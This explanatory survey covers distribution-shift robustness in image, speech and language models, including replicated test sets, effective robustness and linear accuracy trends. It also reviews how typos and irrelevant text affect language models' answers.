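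Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11\times\text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%.$$

Chance cannot explain the drop, since a test set of 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one point. The results also show little sign of a more worrying possibility, that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images over nearly ten years of use. Such tuning should have made later models improve more on the old set than on the new one, but each point gained on the old ImageNet set came with 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have contributed the same amount to every model's drop.

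That leaves a difference between the images themselves. Recht and colleagues recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who said it showed the named object. They meant ImageNetV2 to match the original set on this measure, and they also built two versions from easier images.

| Version of the new test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
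| Matched to the original (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Every image at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected images | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source, yet accuracy varies by 14 points between them. The best and worst convolutional networks in the study differ by about as much, excluding AlexNet and networks with similar accuracy.

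The matching was flawed because, with only about ten workers per image, some unclear pictures got high scores by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this happens more often among raw search results than among ImageNet images, which had already been filtered. In their simplified model, *n* workers judge each image and a constant *k* describes how widely the true frequencies vary. A share *n*/(*n* + *k*) of the matched set then has the intended difficulty, and the rest is like the unfiltered pool. With ten workers and *k* = 4, that remainder would be 29% of the set.

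When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore comes from less clear pictures, so its size is a poor measure of how much worse models perform on new data. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because every model is tested on the same pictures.

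### Accuracy beyond the expected drop

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, turned the regular pattern into a baseline. A model with higher clean accuracy will normally do better on new data too, so a good score there may reflect nothing more than a better model. They fit a curve β to ordinary models, which predicts accuracy on the shifted data from accuracy on the original test set. The effective robustness of a model *f* is what it achieves beyond that prediction:

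$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big).$$

Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, give a version of the curve for the average of five shifted test sets: ImageNetV2, sketches, renditions such as paintings and sculptures (ImageNet-R), objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet), and photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them (ImageNet-A). The fit is a straight line once each accuracy *a* is converted to its log-odds, logit(*a*) = ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)):

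$$\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=0.76\times\text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{original}})-1.49.$$

A model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet has log-odds of ln(0.76/0.24), or 1.15. Multiplying by 0.76 and subtracting 1.49 gives −0.61, which corresponds to an accuracy of 35%. If the model reaches 60% on the shifted sets, it has 25 points of effective robustness, and if it reaches 35%, it has none.

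The next table applies the formula to accuracies that Crabbé and colleagues measured. The CLIP models in the table were not trained on ImageNet's labels. They classify a photograph by choosing the category whose description fits it best.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted sets | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| ViT-B-16, trained on ImageNet | 80% | 41% | 39% | 2 |
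| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 60% | 44% | 23% | 21 |
| The same, trained further on ImageNet | 76% | 43% | 35% | 8 |
| CLIP with a ViT-L-14 | 75% | 72% | 34% | 38 |
| The same, trained further on ImageNet | 85% | 67% | 46% | 21 |

Further training on ImageNet raised the smaller CLIP model's accuracy there by 16 points and lowered it on the shifted sets by one.

A model can have high effective robustness without being useful. A change in training could lower accuracy on both the original and the shifted data and still lift a model above the line, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data. The term "effective robustness" can also mislead, because *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses it for accuracy on the shifted data divided by accuracy on the original data. By that measure, the two ImageNet-trained models in the table score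 43% and 51%, although both lie close to the line.

### Do gains on damaged images carry over?

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Of these models, 86 used a method intended to improve robustness, and 30 were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. The synthetic conditions included repainted images, gradient attacks and 38 corruptions. The researchers compared these with seven natural shifts, which used only unmodified images. Four were new datasets, two consisted of neighbouring video frames with the model scored on its worst frame, and the last was ImageNet-A.

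Many methods improved robustness on the synthetic tests, but these gains barely predicted robustness on ImageNetV2. Effective robustness to corruptions correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation between models. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Recht and colleagues had found the same with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy on their new images fell almost exactly on the line for ordinary models.

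Accuracy on some single corruptions, such as brightening or blurring, correlated more closely with accuracy on the new datasets than the average across corruptions did. But models trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets, so the correlation doesn't show how to improve a model.

On neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models did have effective robustness, 6.7 points on one set and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as do attacked images and their originals. But adversarial training still made ResNet-50 models less accurate on both sets, by 8.5 and 0.7 points on average, because it lowered their accuracy on clean images.

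The clearest success was on ImageNet-R, where augmentation with DeepAugment and AugMix gave 11.2 points of effective robustness. One adversarially trained model had 22.7 points and also gained 5.7 points of accuracy. ImageNet-R's paintings and sculptures lack the textures of real objects, and these training methods may help because they make a network depend less on texture and fine detail. Ordinary new photographs keep these textures, so the same training helps little there. Mintun and colleagues found a similar pattern among corruptions, where training helped most on damage that resembled the training images.

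Larger training sets were the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and they did not always work. A network trained on 300 million Google images lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, but another trained on data from the same source had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet. Accuracy fell on both test sets, but the models stayed on the line. More images of the same kind therefore seem to make a model more accurate but not more robust, at least at this scale.

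ImageNet-A behaves differently because its makers chose images that ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while for stronger models, each additional point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. A test set built from one model's mistakes is hardest for that model and others like it, which is a reason to be careful with averages that include ImageNet-A.

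### Why accuracies fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line can arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every classifier has a skill *s*. If the classifier gets an image right with probability Φ(*s* − τ), its accuracy over the test set is

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

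The accuracies on two test sets, transformed by Φ⁻¹, are then both linear in *s*, and so linear in each other. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, the line relating the two has a slope of 1 and every model drops by the same amount on this scale.

That version fits the ImageNetV2 results surprisingly well. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ImageNet to 67.0% on ImageNetV2, a change of −0.34 after applying Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies. The same change predicts the ImageNetV2 accuracy of very different models.

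| Model | Original test set | Predicted on ImageNetV2 | Measured on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best in the study | 82.9% | 73% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 43% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors, a method older than deep networks | 35.1% | 23% | 24.1% |

The model assumes that all classifiers find the same images hard. Mania and Sra (2020) checked this in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, using the 66 ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues had collected. For each pair of models, they counted the images that the weaker one got right and the stronger one got wrong. These images made up less than 9% of the test set in every pair and less than 5% in 76% of pairs, so the stronger model mostly gets right the images that the weaker one does.

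Mania and Sra prove that accuracies must lie near a line if models are nested in this way and the shift is not too large. Both conditions are necessary. For example, three perfectly nested models might have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% on the original data. If the new data contain four times as many of the images that only the two stronger models get right, and none of those that only the strongest gets right, the accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%. It also follows from the proof that a model with high effective robustness must get different images right than earlier models do.

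Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, start from the data instead. In their theory, the two classes are Gaussian clouds in *d* dimensions, centred at μ and −μ with standard deviation σ. The shift scales the centres by α and the spread by γ, and moves the centres a distance β in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

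$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{original}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

With 3,072 dimensions, β = 0.5 and σ = γ = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.02 at 95% confidence, which corresponds to at most one percentage point of accuracy. In so many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, which is also why random noise changes a model's score far less than an attack of the same size.

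The theory also predicts when the line should fail. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose the most harmful direction for the shift. Extra training data can contain information about the shift and lift a model above the line. The line can also break if the shift changes the shape of the clouds as well as their size.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues looked for the trend across more than 3,000 trained models, from logistic regression to large networks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that a straight line explains.

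| Original data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with synthetic fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras at other sites, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

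Synthetic fog fits the line and some new wildlife photographs do not, so the division between synthetic and natural shifts does not explain the exceptions. The Gaussian theory suggests why noise is one of them. Gaussian noise does not vary in the way photographs do, and it obscures their fine detail first. A model's loss of accuracy then depends on how much it relies on that detail, which cannot be determined from its clean accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested the idea by adding noise that varied in the same way as the photographs, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

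The largest failure was on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for tumours. The shifted data come from a hospital that was not in the training set and that stains and scans its slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Accuracy at the original hospitals would therefore give a new hospital little basis for choosing among these models. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, though strong augmentation reduced it.

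Models that are more accurate on the original test set can even be less accurate on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data and many irrelevant features can together be enough to cause this negative correlation. A model can use irrelevant features to fit the noise in its training set with little harm to its original test accuracy, but when those features change in the new data, its answers change too.

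### CLIP and the choice of baseline

CLIP's effective robustness was far larger than anything in the tests by Taori and colleagues, and the cause could have been its training data, its use of captions or its training method. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues separated these by training CLIP on ImageNet photographs with their original captions, and the advantage disappeared. Crabbé and colleagues measured one such model's accuracy at 25% on ImageNet and 9% on the shifted sets, exactly as the formula predicts. Captions alone therefore do not produce robustness, which has to come from the much more varied images that CLIP normally learns from.

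Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, question whether CLIP had a robustness advantage. Effective robustness compares accuracy on new data with accuracy on the original data, but ImageNet is not CLIP's original data. Shi and colleagues trained CLIP models on YFCC, a collection of captioned Flickr photographs, and compared them with ImageNet models on ImageNetV2. The models that looked more robust were those not trained on data like the baseline: the YFCC models when the baseline was ImageNet, and the ImageNet models when it was a held-out set of YFCC images.

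Their remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from accuracy on both training distributions, *x* and *y*:

$$\text{logit}(\text{predicted accuracy})=w_x\,\text{logit}(x)+w_y\,\text{logit}(y)+b.$$

Under this baseline, the average effective robustness of models trained on LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, fell from 5.96 points to zero. For YFCC models it fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The fit also improved greatly on some test sets. On ImageNet-R, R² for the comparison of LAION and ImageNet models rose from 0.216 to 0.982.

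Despite these results, a model like CLIP that gets 72% right across the shifted sets is still much better for classifying sketches than one that gets 41%. The results do, however, change what one should expect from CLIP on other kinds of images. If it had learned to recognise objects in any style, its advantage should extend to images unlike anything on the web, but there is no reason to expect this if it does well on sketches because it learned from sketches.

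In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted LAION into photographs and renditions and trained CLIP models on each separately. They found that examples in the same style as the test images accounted for a significant portion of CLIP's performance. This adds to the evidence for the second reading, that large web collections mostly make unfamiliar styles familiar.

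Shi and colleagues' method requires knowing what a model was trained on, so it can't be applied to OpenAI's original CLIP, the strongest model in the table above. They fitted their baselines to models trained on only 15 million captioned images. When they tested publicly available LAION models from other groups, the apparent advantage fell from 22.6 points to 1.3 on average, but 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. The baseline is also partly a matter of definition, because including the accuracy a model gains from varied data in the prediction necessarily leaves less to call robustness.

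The newest general-purpose models are still sensitive to simple image edits, despite their varied training data. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression and changes in brightness. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the edits also lowered accuracy in tasks that used the models' output.

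Model size alone does not seem to help much either. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) compared tissue-image models whose parameter counts varied more than a thousandfold. The correlation between size and stability under perturbation ranged from 0.15 to 0.55 across datasets. The paper instead attributes stability to varied pre-training data and good architecture, but it compared finished models that differ in many ways at once, so it cannot cleanly separate these causes.

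### Whisper and new recordings

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, describes Whisper, a speech recognition system. They trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, paired with whatever transcripts came with it. The usual measure of error in speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

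The usual benchmark for speech recognition is LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. Radford and colleagues did not train Whisper on it. They compared their largest model with a version of wav2vec 2.0, another speech model, that was trained on LibriSpeech and had the same error rate on it.

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean portion | 2.7% | 2.7% |
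| TED talks (TED-LIUM) | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Volunteers reading sentences (Common Voice) | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Telephone calls (CallHome) | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Average of 13 sets other than clean LibriSpeech | 29.3% | 12.8% |

A Whisper model had less than half the error rate of a LibriSpeech-trained model on other recordings, although the two had equal error rates on LibriSpeech. Even the smallest Whisper model, with 39 million parameters and a LibriSpeech error rate of 6.7%, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other recordings.

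Shi and colleagues' objection applies here too. wav2vec 2.0 was trained on LibriSpeech and Whisper was not, so the matched figures compare a specialized model on familiar data with a general model on unfamiliar data. Whisper's training audio, which came from the web, probably also includes talks, calls and conversations. The comparison shows how misleading a low LibriSpeech error can be and how much varied training data helps, but it doesn't measure how well Whisper would handle speech that isn't found on the web.

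Radford and colleagues also added noise to LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 other models, most of them trained mainly on LibriSpeech. When the speech had 10,000 times the power of the noise, many of the other models beat Whisper. When the noise was chatter from a crowded pub, Whisper beat all of them once the speech had less than ten times the power of the noise.

In speech, resistance to noise and accuracy on new recordings improved together, unlike in most of the image models that Taori and colleagues tested. This is probably because web audio contains both background noise and many kinds of speaker, so training on it improves both. A method aimed only at added noise would improve results on the noise test but might not help with unfamiliar accents or telephone lines.

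A 2025 replication supports the emphasis on data. In *OLMoASR*, Huong Ngo and colleagues collected and filtered their own web audio, about a million hours of English, and trained a series of models on it. On short recordings from benchmarks that neither model had trained on, their medium-sized model had an average error of 12.8%, compared with 12.4% for the English-only Whisper model of the same size.

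Averages of this kind can hide uneven performance. In *Speech Robust Bench* (2025), Muhammad Shah and colleagues tested speech models on 114 kinds of disturbance. Larger models tended to be more robust, but robustness differed noticeably between English and Spanish speakers and between men and women.

### A bound from robustness to new examples

Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proved a general link between robustness and performance on new examples in *Robustness and Generalization* (2010). Divide the space of all possible labelled inputs into *K* cells. A learning method is robust in their sense if, whenever a training example and another example share a cell, the model's losses on the two differ by at most ε. If the loss never exceeds *M* and the model learned from *n* examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

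$$\big|\text{expected loss}-\text{training loss}\big|\le\varepsilon+M\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The ε accounts for differences within cells. The square root accounts for the chance that the training set has too many examples from some cells and too few from others, and it grows so quickly with the number of inputs that the bound soon becomes useless. Suppose the loss is at most 1, there are two labels and 50,000 training examples, and each input runs from 0 to 1 and is divided into 32 equal ranges, each about as wide as the 8/255 budget for CIFAR-10. At 95% confidence, the square root is 0.04 for one input, 0.24 for two and 1.35 for three, where the bound is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1.

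CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, which gives about 10⁴⁶²⁴ cells. Almost every new photograph falls into a cell that contains no training images, so robustness around the training images places no limit on the loss there. The overfitting seen in adversarial training is consistent with this. Real images occupy only a small part of the space, and dividing it into fewer cells could give a better bound, but nobody knows how to do this for photographs while keeping ε small.

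The theorem also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training set. If they don't, the bound gains a term for how much the share of examples in each cell differs between the two distributions, and more training data doesn't shrink that term. Robustness within cells would still help if the shift only moved examples around inside their cells, but a change from photographs to sketches moves them to other cells.

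### Why a smooth fit needs a large network

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke asked how large a model must be to fit its training data smoothly. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), they measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. They assume that the labels contain some noise and that the inputs are spread out in a way that high-dimensional Gaussian data satisfy. If a model with *p* parameters fits *n* examples of *d* numbers each more closely than the noise should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

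$$\text{Lipschitz constant}\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About *n* parameters can be enough to fit *n* training examples, but a smooth fit takes about *nd*, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a model with 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of √3072, or 55. Lowering that bound to the order of 1 would take about 150 million parameters. A model with too few parameters has to change steeply between neighbouring examples to match their noisy labels, and an adversary can exploit those steep changes.

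The theorem gives a reason why robust networks might need to be much larger than accurate ones, but it does not guarantee that training a large network will find a smooth function. It also does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise in its labels. This matters for the scaling experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues, whose networks had little chance to memorise their training images.

Smoothness guarantees very little about accuracy on unseen distributions. A program that gives every picture the same label is as smooth as a function can be, however inaccurate. A low Lipschitz constant limits how much the output changes only over short distances, and a new photograph of the same kind of object is usually far from every training image in pixel distance. A network could satisfy Bubeck and Sellke's condition, resist every attack within the perturbation budget and still lose as much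 accuracy on ImageNetV2 as an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy.

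## Language models reading misspelt and cluttered text

Before a language model receives a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Many tokenisers build this list by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the pair of adjacent pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text. Common words usually become single tokens, while rare words and misspellings remain split into several.

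Suppose a tokeniser has learned to merge letters into "pro" and "blem", and then to merge those two pieces into "problem". If someone types "porblem", the text contains no "pro", so the last merge can't happen. The splits below are illustrative, since each tokeniser has its own list of merges.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| problem | problem |
| porblem | por + blem |
| 48 | 48 |
| 84 | 84 |

The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, for each token. It learned the vector for "problem" from uses of that word, but if the misspelling "porblem" is split into "por" and "blem", it learned the vectors for those pieces mostly from other words. Later layers have to combine the pieces and use the rest of the sentence to recover the meaning. A typo that turns 48 into 84 causes a different difficulty, because 84 is an ordinary token that doesn't look wrong in itself.

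Models partly learn this recovery during training. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-7B, through training. They gave it prompts with typos and correctly spelt prompts cut into unusual tokens, such as "prob" and "able" for "probable". Both changes moved the model's internal state away from the one produced by the ordinary prompt. As training went on, the average shift shrank in every layer they plotted except the last, where it grew.

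### Typos in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates human typing mistakes. It replaces a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard for the text's language, adds a neighbouring letter, drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed by different hands. Longer words get more typos, and numbers get none, whether written in digits or in words. On average, people judged 10 of 15 English sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with random typos. Arabic was the only one of the twelve languages in which the imitated typos did not look more natural than random ones.

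One study tested 18 open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, where 10% means one typo for every ten words. Typos had the least effect on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On this task, Qwen models scored almost the same with 10% typos as with none, and OLMo models, which were trained mainly on English, lost less than 10 points even at 70%. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell much more, with the Qwen models dropping from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at the highest typo rate.

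Larger models lost a smaller share of their score in two of the three families. The table gives the relative loss at a 10% typo rate, averaged over tasks and languages.

| Family (billions of parameters) | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1, 4, 12) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo (1, 7, 13) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen (1.7, 4, 8) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Training models to follow instructions and putting worked examples in the prompt both raise scores on clean text, but neither reduced the loss from typos. Language had a larger effect on the loss. With 10% typos, Gemma models lost 1.5% of their score in German and 2.8% in French, but 9.7% in Arabic, 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Their score in English rose slightly.

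Models also performed better with realistic typos than with random ones. At a 70% typo rate, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 38.8% of maths problems with realistic typos and 12.0% with random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the model's training data contained realistic typos. However, the model solved only 16.4% with changes that real people had made in Wikipedia's edit history. Some of those edits replace a word with one of a different meaning, so the comparison is not a clean test of the explanation.

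### Swapped letters and filler words

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of misspelt words and added filler words. They replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key, swapped two adjacent letters, or inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know". They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, and repeated the experiment with three random samples. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, at a perturbation rate of 10% of words.

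| Model | Clean | Filler words | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 84.0% | 70.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 80.2% | 72.9% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 70.9% | 51.8% | 42.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 37.8% | 27.6% | 20.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B solved 16.3% of the problems when 30% of words had swapped letters, but 84.0% when filler words were added at the same rate. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, misspelling 10% of words lowered the four models' scores by 5 to 12 points. A passage often gives several clues to the answer, so a model can misread one word and still answer correctly.

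These losses on maths problems are much larger than those in the multilingual study, probably in part because Zhu and colleagues allowed typos in numbers. In 237 cases where a model had solved the clean version of a problem, they found that 77% of the answers became wrong when the swapped characters included a digit, compared with 33% when they did not. If 48 apples become 84, a model that correctly solves the printed problem is marked wrong, so part of the measured loss comes from lost information. However, models also appear to fail on many problems whose numbers are intact.

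### The attention account and its tests

Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage to "attention diversion". In each layer, a language model assigns a weight to each earlier token when it processes the current one. The weights add up to 1, so giving weight to the pieces of a misspelt word leaves less for the other tokens. With letters swapped in 30% of words, these pieces received 53% of the attention in Qwen3.5-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. Filler words never received more than 2.5%.

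The first check tested whether the extra tokens alone could explain the loss. On 500 problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.4% of the clean versions, 66.2% with harmless padding, 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos and 68.2% with swapped letters. The last three conditions had about the same number of tokens. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so these differences are weak evidence. The typos also did much less harm here than in the main experiment, where the same model lost 18 and 28 points. A larger analysis of 4,160 answers that were right on clean text gives better evidence that token count alone does not explain the loss. An increase of one standard deviation in how badly the words broke up nearly doubled the odds of a wrong answer, and the effect grew after accounting for prompt length.

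They then ran the model on misspelt problems while copying its attention weights, its token vectors, or both from a run on the clean text. The table shows the share of lost accuracy on GSM8K that this recovered. A negative figure means accuracy fell further.

| Copied from the clean run | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −41% | −25% | −59% |
| Token vectors | 56% | 25% | −27% |
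| Both | 71% | 54% | 45% |

Attending to the right place does not help if the wrong pieces are still there. The estimates are rough because each comes from 100 problems. For Llama with both restored, the 95% interval runs from 41% to 103%. For Qwen, the original loss was too small to give a useful estimate.

Other results suggest that diverted attention is not harmful in itself. When Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in the part of a problem needed for the answer, accuracy fell by 21 points. Swapping letters in an irrelevant sentence of equal length lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, which is within the range of chance, although attention went to the misspelt words in both cases. They also imitated the errors a scanner makes when it confuses similar characters. These errors broke words into more pieces than any other change they tried, yet Llama-3.3-70B still solved 91% of the maths problems,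 compared with 95% on clean text and 79% with swapped letters.

The effect of a misspelling depends on where it occurs and which tokens it produces. It does the most harm when it affects information that the answer depends on and that can't be recovered from the rest of the text, such as a number that appears only once. Filler words are harmless because they leave every original word in place.

Correcting the text first can recover some of the lost accuracy, but it can also introduce new errors. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy Llama-3.1-8B lost on BoolQ to neighbouring-key typos, but it made results worse after swapped letters, sometimes by choosing a real but wrong word. Asking the model to repair the text recovered half the loss on maths problems with neighbouring-key typos, but it cut accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote facts in the passage that the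 question asked about. Zhu and colleagues also built a detector that found most misspelt words without access to the clean text, but the correction step restored the original word only 67 to 70% of the time and brought no reliable gain.

### Correct but irrelevant text

Correctly spelt text can also mislead a model. In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *GSM-Symbolic*, in which they turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. In a related test, they added statements that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Accuracy fell by up to 65 points, and even OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model on this test, lost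 about 17. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating patterns from their training data and not really reasoning.

Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that chance could explain much of the variation between versions with different names and numbers. If a model solves 80% of such problems on average, its score on sets of 100 problems will vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. This objection hardly applies to the added statements, which caused much larger losses. An OpenAI researcher replied that better prompts could probably correct those failures. Mehrdad Farajtabar, one of the Apple researchers, answered that this might work for simple distractions but not for complex ones. The kiwi problem can also be read as a trick question, since a mention of small fruit in a puzzle is usually relevant.

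Later tests gave mixed results. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models maths problems with partly worked solutions, some of them padded with needless remarks. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 6%, even for the smallest models. But this test was easier because the padded solutions contained the correct reasoning, and the one in the published example even includes the final answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues added irrelevant details to simple counting questions. Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted the longer they reasoned, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions better.

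### A changed answer need not be a wrong one

The tests so far count wrong answers, but for many requests there is no agreed right answer to compare with. One can still measure stability, by checking whether an irrelevant change to the request changes the response. Suppose that typos turn a share *a* of answers from right to wrong, a share *b* from wrong to right, and a share *c* from one wrong answer to another. Then

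$$\text{loss of accuracy}=a-b,\qquad \text{share of changed answers}=a+b+c.$$

If noise changes 10% of answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although at least a fifth of the answers have changed. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to answer 100 maths problems without writing out its steps, Zhu and colleagues measured 42% accuracy on clean text and 50% on text with neighbouring-key typos. At least eight answers must have changed from wrong to right, probably by luck.

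A language model can answer the same text differently depending on how it is split into tokens. Jain and colleagues gave a model correctly spelt problems split in different ways and removed all randomness from its choice of words. The model solved some problems only with one of the unusual splits.

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT altered patients' messages in nine ways while keeping the clinical facts. The changes included adding typos or extra spaces, making the tone uncertain or dramatic, and changing or removing signs of gender. They asked four language models whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or receive further tests or other resources. After the changes, the models were about 7 to 9% more likely to recommend managing at home. Dramatic language had the largest effect.

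Some of these changes are defensible, since a doctor may learn something about the patient from an uncertain tone. It is much harder to find a medical reason why extra spaces should make a visit less necessary. A medical system needs tests of both stability and accuracy, with accuracy measured against clinicians' judgements.

### Reasoning for longer about misspelt text

The available results do not show that models recover from typos better when they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, as many recent models can, even though they could use that reasoning to reconsider a strange word. Zhu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and set to high, on 100 questions from each benchmark. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when they altered 10% of words. PIQA asks about everyday physical tasks, and HellaSwag asks which ending best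 continues a text.

| Benchmark | Neighbouring key, reasoning off | Neighbouring key, reasoning on | Swapped letters, reasoning off | Swapped letters, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

They conclude that reasoning makes the damage worse. The averages support this, but most of the difference comes from HellaSwag. Without it, the average loss from neighbouring-key typos is 10.3 points with reasoning off and 12.0 with it on, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few questions. On PIQA, reasoning reduced the loss. It is safer to conclude that reasoning did not reliably protect GPT-5.4 from typos.

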